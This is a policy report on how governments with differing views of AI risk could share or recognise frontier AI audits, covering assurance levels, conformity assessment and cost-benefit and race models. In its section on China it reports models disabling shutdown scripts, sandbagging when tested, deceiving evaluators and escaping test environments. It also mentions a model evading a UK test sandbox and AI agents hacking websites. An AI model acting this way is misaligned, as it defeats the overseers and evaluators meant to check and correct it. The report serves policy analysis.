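# International coordination of AI auditing when governments disagree about risks

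## What is an AI audit, and what does it mean to accept another country's?

An AI audit is an independent examination of a developer's systems, practices and safety claims against stated criteria, by an examiner who has access to non-public information. This report is about audits of frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. A small number of companies build these models and sell access to them in many countries. A government in any of those countries that wants to know whether a model is safe enough can order its own audit or rely on one carried out elsewhere.

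AI auditing is a new practice. The US companies that signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety in September 2026 agreed only on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of that month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The terminology is also unsettled. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the US advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), uses "third-party AI assessment" as a loose name for several related practices.

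### Evaluation, verification and audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the fullest attempt to define the terms. Brundage, its lead author, has a stake in auditing. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he introduces an organisation that exists to promote frontier AI auditing and plans pilot audits. The paper's definitions are useful even to readers who don't share his enthusiasm for auditing.

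An evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation running it. Researchers typically give a system a series of questions or scenarios and study its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Some evaluations test for abilities, such as hacking, and others for bad behaviour, such as lying. Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true. If a company states how much computing power it used to train a model, a verifier checks the records and may never question the model itself.

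In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technology and claims, and gives assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to both evaluate and verify, with deep access to non-public information. A test of a model's hacking ability is an evaluation, whoever runs it. It becomes part of an audit when an independent examiner compares the result with a criterion and checks how far the result holds for the system on sale.

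Companies can also audit themselves. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that reports to the company's board and has very wide access to internal information. Its findings may help an outside auditor, but a foreign government that relied on them would still be trusting the company to report on itself.

Testing the model alone leaves a great deal out. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the setting of the test. Brundage and colleagues list ways a correct finding can mislead. For example, the auditor may examine the flagship product while a riskier model runs inside the company, or the company may loosen a filter or connect a new tool a week after the test. They conclude that auditors should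 examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Gomez and colleagues expect conclusions about a model's behaviour to become outdated quickly, as people discover new ways round its safeguards, and conclusions about governance to last longest. So a government that receives an audit from abroad needs to know its date and scope as well as its result.

### Four levels of assurance

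Audits differ in how much confidence they justify. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to express this.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between paper and practice; any concealment |
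| 2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the model's inner workings; samples of training logs; computing records; incident history; staff in several departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; broken internal rules in the areas sampled | Problems in unsampled areas; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | All models and training data; any process or decision the auditor chooses | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware supply chains |
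| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; sites, at short notice, by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

The auditor takes less on trust at each higher level. At level 1, the auditor accepts most company statements at face value, and a typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. The paper acknowledges that some professions would not call this an audit. At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the company followed its own rules before release. Level 4 borrows from arms control and is meant for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

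They recommend level 1 as the floor for frontier AI generally, partly because it matches the best of current practice, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. For example, "leading" could mean any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. The authors guess that level 1 costs $300,000 to $600,000 and level 2 costs $1 million or more. The higher cost is easier to justify for the leaders, whose systems will pose the greatest risks first, and a level 1 audit reveals little about a company beyond the one system it covers. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. The authors attach "very high uncertainty" to all these figures. In January 2026 they judged level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible.

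The recommendation reflects what auditors can do soon and at a tolerable cost. It does not establish that level 2 is enough for the dangers that worry the more alarmed governments. A level 2 auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone, which a government that distrusts a foreign developer may doubt. The paper also states that much of its analysis assumes developed, largely Western countries, and that it does not address the cultural and political difficulties of extending audits to countries such as China.

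### From the rule to the government's decision

An audit report has consequences only as part of a longer chain, which starts with a rule about who must be audited and how often. Criteria then turn the rule into something an auditor can check. If the rule requires "adequate safeguards", for example, somebody has to decide which attacks the safeguards must withstand. Brundage and colleagues find no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier AI, and they note that existing regulations mostly require a company to have a safety policy without specifying much of its content.

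The auditor gathers evidence and compares it with the criteria, and an accreditor assesses the auditor. Accreditation is a formal finding that an auditor, laboratory or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in how it operates. The last condition comes from ISO/IEC 17000, the international standard for this vocabulary, as Gaia-X's *Accreditation* records. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, though she has a commercial interest in it because she runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance. Brundage and colleagues would give that job to a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US non-profit that inspects the auditors of listed companies. They would let several governments appoint and remove the new body's board members so that no single government could capture it.

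The auditor's report should state the audit's scope, anything it left out, the assurance level, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them. Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to the company's board and in some cases to regulators, and give the public a summary. A foreign regulator with only the summary could not trace how the auditor reached its conclusions.

The last step is a government decision to allow the model on the market, demand changes, or take no action. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, predicts that many governments will want confidence in a model's safety testing before they allow its deployment. The ISO vocabulary separates the auditor's report from the government's decision. According to a note in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, an assessor's statement that something meets the requirements carries no legal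 guarantee of its own.

Existing audit arrangements can be missing several parts. The White House accord commits its signatories to using an outside auditor, but National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord sets no detailed technical standards for the tests, names no auditors and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance.

### Mutual recognition, equivalence and harmonisation

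Trade officials have long dealt with a more modest version of the same problem. They use the general term "conformity assessment" for checking that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. According to BSI, the British standards body, this includes testing, inspection, certification and accreditation.

A hypothetical factory makes electric kettles in one country and exports them to another. The home country requires a switch that cuts the power when the kettle boils dry, while the importing country requires a fuse that melts at a set temperature.

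Harmonisation means making the rules or standards the same. Both countries might settle on the switch, but the kettle could still face two tests if each country insists on its own laboratory. Mutual recognition means that the governments accept each other's test results, audits or certificates without repeating them. The rules can stay different. A laboratory near the factory tests the kettle against the importing country's fuse rule, and the importing country accepts the certificate. Equivalence means that one government finds that another's rules, though different, achieve the same level of protection. The importing country would decide that the switch prevents fires as well as its fuse does, and would admit kettles that have only the switch.

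If the importing country instead worries mostly about children pulling kettles off the counter, a finding about fires doesn't help. Governments can recognise each other's laboratories while disagreeing about the danger, but equivalence requires them to agree at least on what the rules should protect people from.

The World Trade Organization's rules on product standards similarly base trust on the "adequate and enduring technical competence" of assessors in the exporting country. ILAC, the international association of laboratory accreditors, quotes this provision as recognition of accreditation. But the rules cover goods, and a company that offers its model over the internet is probably selling a service, so for AI audits they are more useful as a source of ideas than of obligations.

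### Five things a government can accept from abroad

A country can accept another's audits to different degrees. The WTO (2014) handbook includes an "Indicative List of Approaches" for accepting the results of foreign conformity assessment. For AI audits, this section distinguishes five degrees of acceptance, ordered from the least judgment left to the other country to the most.

A government can accept raw test evidence: the questions put to the model, its answers, the logs and the scores. Its own analysts then draw the conclusions. They must be able to interpret the evidence, and the government has to trust that the record is genuine and complete. Some records are difficult to share. Brundage and colleagues warn that test questions and answer keys in fields such as biosecurity may themselves contain dangerous information.

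A government can accept a foreign auditor's competence. A firm accredited abroad may then carry out audits under the receiving country's rules, and the receiving government keeps its own criteria and pass mark. It trusts the foreign accreditor to judge whether the firm is competent.

Accepting a method goes further. The government agrees that a certain procedure is a sound way to measure, say, whether a model can help someone to make a weapon. Any blind spot in the procedure comes with it. A model may deliberately underperform in a test, which researchers call sandbagging, and if the agreed method does not look for this, both countries will miss it. (One could argue about the order at this point. Some governments might trust a published procedure sooner than a foreign firm.)

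A verdict is the auditor's conclusion that a company meets the criteria or that its models pose little risk. A government that accepts a verdict also accepts someone else's view of which dangers count and how much risk is tolerable. Two governments can agree on every test score and still disagree about whether a model's risk is low.

Finally, a government can accept another country's permission to sell or deploy a model. It then admits the model without deciding for itself, so it relies on every step of the other country's process, including that government's weighing of benefits against dangers.

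### One developer, three audits

A hypothetical developer, Quillon, is based in the country of Arden and also sells its model in Brava and Corin. Arden's government fears that AI will soon help people build biological weapons. Brava's worries more about young users becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots. Corin's thinks a catastrophe is unlikely and wants the product quickly. All three governments require a level 2 audit.

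In this example, each audit costs $1 million, the bottom of the range that Brundage and colleagues suggest, and takes three months. Of that $1 million, $600,000 goes on testing, $250,000 on records and interviews, and $150,000 on applying the country's criteria and writing the verdict (this split is made up). Three separate audits cost $3 million and take nine months if they run one after another. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 110 days between major model releases. At that pace, Quillon would have released two newer models before the last report arrived. If the audits run at the same time, three teams question the same safety staff, and three sets of outsiders handle a version of the model with its safeguards removed.

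If Brava and Corin accept the evidence from Arden's audit, each still pays $150,000 for its own verdict, and Brava spends another $200,000 on tests of emotional dependence, which Arden never ran. The total falls to $1.5 million. If Brava also accepts the competence of Arden's auditor, the same team can run the extra tests, and no second group needs access to the unguarded model. But Brava and Corin lose an independent check, so if Arden's auditor overlooked something, nobody else is likely to find it. Adopting Arden's test method for future audits would make the results easier to compare, but Brava would have to press Arden to add the tests it cares about.

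Accepting Arden's verdict saves the remaining $500,000, but Brava loses its say on the harm that worries it most. Corin becomes bound by Arden's more cautious judgment and may have to wait for a model it would have admitted. Accepting Arden's permission as well saves no more audit fees, only the time Brava and Corin would have spent on their own decisions. Both also lose control over the conditions of sale unless they have kept the power to suspend sales.

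If the arrangement is mutual, it also carries a risk for Arden. Arden would have to accept verdicts from Corin, whose criteria are looser, so one of Quillon's competitors could get its audit there and then sell in Arden.

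## What exactly do governments disagree about?

Arden, Brava and Corin all required the same level of audit, but each government wanted to learn something different from it. Real governments differ in several ways at once. When critics say a government doesn't take AI risk seriously, they could mean that it doubts the danger, worries about a different one, or knows about the danger and accepts it.

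### Five disagreements

Governments can disagree about how likely dangerous capabilities are and how soon they will arrive. A government that expects AI to help people build biological weapons within two years will want an audit before the next model comes out, while one that expects this in twenty years can reasonably wait. This disagreement is about facts, so better evidence could narrow it.

Governments can disagree about which dangers count. Some worry about misuse, where people use AI to do harm, such as breaking into a power company's computers, or about loss of control, where an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. Others worry more about who controls information, about jobs, or about depending on foreign companies for a technology their economies need. For example, Brava worries about emotional dependence on chatbots, which Arden's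 auditor never tested for.

Governments can disagree about risk tolerance, which is how much of an agreed risk they will accept for the benefits. Suppose Arden and Corin both believe that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that costs $50 billion. The expected loss is $50 million a year. If the model would add $200 million a year to each economy, Corin might admit it because the expected benefit exceeds the expected loss. Arden might refuse because it accepts no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that large. They agree on the model's risks and benefits, so an auditor could change the outcome only by revising the 1 in 1,000 estimate.

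Governments also care about who would bear the harm. A developer's home country gets most of the jobs and tax revenue, while the damage can occur anywhere. For example, Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that in 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves) from the US company OpenAI hacked into websites including an Australian government portal. According to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), the countries most exposed to AI's consequences have had the least say in designing the rules.

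Finally, a government may believe that AI is dangerous and still think it would be worse for a rival to get ahead. Evidence of danger can then make it less cautious. If an auditor finds that a new model is alarmingly good at hacking, a government that had doubted the danger might start to require safeguards, but one that fears a rival might try to get the model into its own armed forces sooner.

### The United States

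President Donald Trump opposes global regulation of AI but says he is open to some guardrails. On 19 November 2026 he told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which he calls SI, for superintelligence. According to Anews' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026), he described the technology as "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that need careful management. Less than two weeks earlier he had told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that the risks were manageable and that he didn't mind guardrails. His condition, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), was that regulation must not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China.

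These statements are consistent if the guardrails are American. *'China has no guardrails'*, in Financial Express, reports that Trump said he was ready to work on safeguards with the Democrats, who had just won the midterm elections. A law passed by Congress would keep the decision in Washington, unlike an international regulator. His technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, was blunter, saying in New Delhi that the administration would "totally reject global governance of AI", according to Common Dreams.

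Trump has been less consistent about the danger itself than about China. In May he said that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, had discussed possibly working together on guardrails in areas including biological, nuclear and cyber risks, according to Salvador's *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (2026), an article on a pro-Trump advocacy group's website. In September he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax". On China, he told CBS, "If we don't have it, China's going to have it."

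The administration's documents are more specific about which dangers matter. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet from June, describes an order that prioritises the cyber defence of military and civilian government systems, with the aim of keeping the United States the global leader in AI. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), another White House fact sheet from the same month, describes a defence and intelligence memorandum that tells agencies to adopt AI faster and to ensure that the systems they use are "robust, steerable, controllable". So the administration plans for AI that its operators might fail to control, at least in its own forces, but neither fact sheet treats that as a reason to slow down.

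### China

China's most detailed account of AI dangers is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In the preface, TC260 states that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then speed up the next round. It calls for vigilance in case the speed and direction of AI development exceed what humans can predict and control.

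The framework also describes models that acquire permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive their evaluators and hide their real abilities. TC260 cites industry reports that some models changed or disabled a shutdown script to carry on with a task, while others noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse. Others broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 adds that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations, which is a problem for any government that plans to rely on audits.

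These concerns are older than the 2026 debate. The 2024 edition said that nobody could rule out a future AI that replicates itself and competes with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The 2025 edition added that such an AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence. Xi said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control".

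TC260's list of dangers goes well beyond loss of control. It includes training data that spoils a model's values, emotional dependence on robots built to resemble people, and models that produce illegal information, which the Chinese state defines broadly. Its supply chain risks include "individual countries" using export controls to cut off chips, software and services. The US government regards those controls as a safeguard. TC260 also criticizes closed models, which most leading US companies sell, as hard for outsiders to audit, but it acknowledges that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model.

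On tolerance, TC260 gives development and security equal weight but names innovation as the first priority. It also proposes research into shared norms for catastrophic risks. All of this is guidance. Technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that China's binding rules are elsewhere and that the framework gives no independent evaluator an enforceable right to examine a model during training.

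Chinese policymakers generally see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety research group Concordia AI, told reporters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ over how to frame and rank them. This is plausible for the experts, but the two governments may not agree to the same extent. China's state security minister, for example, wrote in September that advanced US models could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure.

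### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU gives more weight to individual rights. Its AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so it covers harms such as being unfairly refused a job or a loan. For the most capable models, the European Commission's 2025 code of practice lists four dangers that developers must always consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

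In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, and it added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in the National Law Review. Since the EU kept the duties, the delay is better evidence of how much risk it will tolerate while companies prepare than of a belief that high-risk uses are safe. The new bans concern a harm that is already happening, so EU governments could agree on them without forecasting future risks.

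The UK government has concentrated on severe dangers. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced AI models. When ministers changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, they said it would focus on serious risks with security implications and would leave out bias and freedom of speech. So the UK and the EU could both want a model tested for whether it can help with weapons, while the EU also wants it tested for discrimination. The institute has seen directly that models can be hard to contain. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got round the restrictions of one of the institute's test environments. The government considers such dangers serious enough to pay for testing, but its *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 lists no bill on frontier AI.

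### India, Brazil and the fear of missing out

India's government published national guidelines on AI governance in November 2025. One of the guidelines' seven principles puts innovation ahead of restraint, other things being equal. The guidelines also list loss of control among the risks, so India seems to differ from more cautious governments mainly in how much risk it will tolerate and what it would lose by waiting.

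Brazil has put more emphasis on who owns the technology. In July 2025 it hosted a summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and India. The leaders adopted a statement on AI governance in which they asked for the United Nations to have the central role and stressed digital sovereignty and fair access for developing countries. For a government with these priorities, depending on a foreign model is a danger even if the model behaves perfectly.

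Many other countries seem to share this view. Before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. EIN Presswire reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The figures combine rich and poor governments, so they don't isolate the views of developing countries, but they fit an earlier prediction. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) warned that a narrow focus on advanced AI's dangers would frustrate countries more worried about missing out on AI's benefits. They thought such countries might make up much of the world, including some, like China and France, that hoped to build up their own AI industries.

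### Why informed governments can differ

Governments that consult good forecasters can still get very different answers. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which it published in June 2026, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The definition of AGI was demanding, requiring AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute thinks its median expert may be well behind actual progress in AI, judging by recent test results.

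The AI Futures Project, a US forecasting group, expects faster progress. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, estimates that the length of task an AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. The group forecasts that a leading AI company will fully automate coding around the end of this decade. Part of the gap between these forecasts and 2050 comes from different definitions, since an AI could replace a company's programmers years before it outperformed the best lawyers, architects and accountants.

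Some of the disagreement between governments is real, and small differences in how fast they assume AI is improving lead to very different forecasts. Suppose an AI can complete tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. If that length doubles every four months, the AI systems of two years later will be able to complete tasks of 1,024 hours, about half a working year. If it doubles every seven months, the figure is about 170 hours, or one working month. Two governments could therefore accept the same measurement today and reasonably disagree about whether audits of, say, automated AI research are urgent.

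The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research by independent experts, describes several possible paths for AI progress up to 2030 without choosing between them. Progress could slow or plateau, perhaps because data or energy run short, continue at the current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. Sceptical and alarmed governments can both find their expectations within that range. None of these forecasts gives the probability of a catastrophe. To judge whether a new capability would lead to harm, a government also has to make assumptions about who would use it, how well safeguards would work, and how quickly society could adapt.

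### Does shared science narrow the gap?

The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report series at its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the EU, according to Pouget and colleagues. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the series, and the UK's AI Security Institute provided the secretariat for the 2026 edition. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on that edition, but the United States declined to back it, according to *TIME*. Most of the leading AI developers are therefore based in a country that has not formally committed to the report's account of the risks.

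Governments disagreed from the beginning. Ireland's representative on the advisory panel dissented from the 2024 interim edition because its general tone seemed "excessively negative". The dissent was about emphasis, so further experiments probably would not have resolved it. Pouget and colleagues point out that the report covered only risks, while many governments cared as much or more about benefits, and that it could not use secret or company-owned data. They consider shared scientific understanding necessary but not sufficient for cooperation.

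The UN set up a panel with a broader membership and remit. Its 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity, with Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The central finding of the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, is that governments need scientific evidence to act, but it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio's warning that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm.

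An alarmed government can take this finding as a strong reason to require audits before the evidence is complete. A sceptical government can answer that science cannot guarantee the safety of many things, and that the lack of a guarantee does not establish how likely harm is. Both positions are consistent with the finding. The governments disagree about how much uncertainty to tolerate and who should have to prove what.

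The panel gave more attention than the UK-led report to the concerns of poorer countries. Many of these countries depend on technology they cannot build, inspect, audit or adapt, according to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026). The panel also found that the more than 40 existing governance frameworks are fragmented and that hardly anyone tests whether they work. So a government that claims its rules are safer usually has little evidence.

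McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, doubts that a scientific panel can keep politics out of its work because, he argues, decisions about what counts as a risk or an opportunity always reflect political assumptions. In his view, the UN panel assumed that AI should spread quickly through the developing world, even though this would deepen dependence on a few companies. A government can accept all the panel's evidence and still reject that assumption.

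Experts who judge the dangers differently sometimes recommend similar precautions. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November and co-led by Zeng Yi of Renmin University of China and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, ranks misuse and crime, damage to the reliability of information, and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns. It calls the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe "insufficiently understood". Even so, where consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment and setting capability thresholds in advance. The report doesn't represent any government, but its recommendation suggests that governments could agree on when to test before they settle their disagreement about what the tests will show.

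### Belief and bargaining position

A government's bargaining position, which is what its officials say or avoid saying to get a better deal, can differ widely from what they actually believe about a danger. Before the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, for example, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported the same day that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. Within days they had agreed to create a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents. Trump's public remark understated his government's interest in the subject.

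China's response to American calls for a slowdown is also hard to interpret. On 14 September the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering" and confrontation over AI. The next day he called for prompt safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control", as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports. Dario Amodei, the head of the US developer Anthropic, had combined his call for a slower pace with proposals to block chip sales to China and preserve the American lead. Beijing could reject that package while sharing his fear of losing control. Zhao reads Guo's criticism as a reply to the framing, in which case it doesn't show what China thinks of any particular way to slow down.

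Officials within one government may also disagree. Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over, but his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China needed to discuss uncontrollable agents. In late November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Outsiders must rely on Bessent's account of what the two presidents meant by it and whether either would accept any check on it.

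Statements are better evidence of belief when they have a downside for the speaker. TC260's warnings about deceptive models create work and expense for Chinese developers, and the committee has raised loss of control in three successive editions, beginning two years before the American executives' appeals, so the concern is probably not only for show. The complaint about export controls in the same document is weaker evidence, because it serves a diplomatic aim and has no downside for China. The framework also includes a full English version, so TC260 clearly had foreign readers in mind. Similarly, the White House's demand for controllable military AI is better evidence than a summit speech, because American soldiers would suffer if the systems failed.

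Outsiders can often tell from this kind of evidence which dangers a government recognises, but rarely how likely it thinks they are, because governments seldom publish probability estimates. Risk tolerance is even harder to observe, since a government that hopes for concessions has good reason to hide how much risk it would accept. Trump's remark about guardrails could reflect a change of mind, the Democrats' election victory, or preparation for his next meeting with Xi, and his public statements are consistent with all three.

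## How should a government's view of the risk affect its decision to require audits?

To decide whether audits are worthwhile, a government only needs to know whether the danger is above a certain level. That level depends on how much audits cost and how well they work. Two governments can therefore disagree widely about the danger and still both have good reason to require audits.

### A break-even rule

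Suppose a government is considering a year of compulsory audits. Let p be the probability of severe harm from AI in that year without audits, L the loss this harm would cause at home, r the share of the risk that audits would remove, and C the full cost of the audits. Audits pay if:

p × L × r > C

Dividing both sides by L × r gives the break-even probability, C ÷ (L × r). Suppose, with invented numbers, that L is $2 trillion, r is 10% and C is $2 billion. Then L × r is $200 billion and C is 1% of that, so audits are worth requiring if p is above 1%. A government that puts p at 2% and another that puts it at 20% disagree by a factor of ten, but both should require audits, while a third that puts it at 0.5% should not.

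L includes only the loss in the government's own country. If a quarter of the $2 trillion loss occurs there, the break-even probability rises to 4%, and the government that estimates the risk at 2% no longer has a reason to require audits on its own.

Accepting foreign audits can greatly reduce C. If C falls to $0.5 billion, the break-even probability drops to 0.25% when the whole loss falls at home, and to 1% when only a quarter does. This assumes that foreign audits work as well as domestic ones would. If they remove only 2.5% of the risk, because the foreign auditor never tests for some of the harms that worry the government, the break-even probability when the whole loss falls at home goes back up to 1% despite the lower C.

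Auditors' fees would be a small part of C. Brundage and colleagues guess that a level 2 audit would cost $1 million, so twenty audits would cost $20 million, or 1% of the invented $2 billion. Most of the rest would be the cost of delay, as hospitals and businesses wait for better models. If fees were the only cost, the break-even probability would be 0.01%. A sceptical government may therefore object to audits mainly because it expects long delays, even if it says the danger is exaggerated. The value of r is also mostly a guess, since hardly anyone tests whether existing safety frameworks work.

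Under this rule, a 1% chance of losing $2 trillion counts the same as a certain loss of $20 billion. A government with a low tolerance for disasters might give each dollar of catastrophic loss triple weight, which would lower the break-even probability from 1% to about 0.33%. The calculation is least useful for human extinction, because nobody can defend a particular price for it, and if the loss L is large enough, almost any probability p will justify almost any cost.

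### Could the result change the decision?

An audit reduces risk only if somebody acts on the result. So r depends partly on what the government already believes.

Suppose that admitting a safe model would gain a country $10 billion, admitting a dangerous one would cause a net loss of $90 billion, and refusing the model would leave the country no better or worse off. The government should admit the model if it thinks the chance of danger is below 10%. It can also ask for an audit first. A perfect auditor would always be right, but a more realistic one might flag about 80% of dangerous models and mistakenly flag about 10% of safe ones. The table gives the value of each audit before subtracting its cost. The numbers here and in the table are invented.

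| Government's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous | Decision without an audit | Value of a perfect audit | Value of the realistic audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Admit | $0.9 billion | Nothing |
| 5% | Admit | $4.5 billion | $2.65 billion |
| 10% | Could go either way | $9 billion | $6.3 billion |
| 30% | Refuse | $7 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 60% | Refuse | $4 billion | Nothing |

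An audit is most useful to a government that is unsure whether to admit a model. If a government initially puts the risk at 1%, an alarm raises its estimate to about 7.5%, which is still below the 10% threshold for refusing the model, so it would admit the model anyway. If a government starts at 60%, a clean report lowers its estimate only to 25%, so it would still refuse. Neither government should pay for an audit, because the result would not change its decision.

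These two governments would want different improvements to the audit, and an audit that satisfies one may be useless to the other. The sceptical government would start to act on alarms if the auditor raised them about fewer than roughly 7% of safe models, so it has reason to ask for stricter proof before an auditor reports a danger. The alarmed government would start to trust clean reports if the auditor caught more than about 93% of dangerous models, so it has reason to demand deeper access and higher assurance levels.

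Governments can do more than admit or refuse a model. A sceptical government that would never ban a model over an audit's warning might still tell the company to repair a filter, and an alarmed government might let a few vetted customers use a model it would not release to the public. Audits are more useful when the government has easy ways to respond to them.

### Harm that crosses borders

Suppose that four countries of equal size would each bear a quarter of the $2 trillion loss, and that all four governments put p at 2%. A single $2 billion programme of audits would protect all four countries. Each government expects the programme to save its own country $1 billion, so none of them will pay for it alone. Together they expect to save $4 billion, and if they split the bill equally, each would pay $0.5 billion for a benefit of $1 billion. They therefore need an arrangement to share the cost,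 even though they agree about the risk.

Governments may also free-ride on each other's audits. If the fictional Arden audits the developer Quillon and Quillon repairs its model for all its customers, Brava is safer without paying anything. A second audit, ordered by Brava, would help only by finding what Arden's auditor had missed. If it removed a further 1% of the risk, Brava's break-even probability would be 10% instead of 1%, so Brava could sensibly rely on Arden. But if Arden's government reasons the same way and waits for Brava, neither will order an audit. Brava also gets no protection if Quillon repairs only the version it sells in Arden.

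### The fear of slowing down alone

A government may also worry that if it makes its own developers wait for audits, a rival will get ahead. Economists and political scientists have studied this worry with models of technology races.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best known of these models, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

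If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety raises its chance of winning in proportion to 1/µ. At safety level s and enmity e, winning instead of losing is worth s × e. Each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n, and the cut makes a disaster more likely if the team wins. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With µ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity reduces it to zero for two teams and 60% for five.

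Information increases the risk in this model. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay in front. This is a reason for governments to be cautious about publishing audit results in full, but later work suggests that information can also help. According to *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), a state that overestimates its rival may take too many risks, and one that learns it is far behind may give up the race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that can change speed at any time and found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest capabilities for a while. An auditor who inspects the firms could shorten that period. Disclosure could therefore calm a race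 or intensify it, depending on how close the rivals turn out to be and how much each fears losing.

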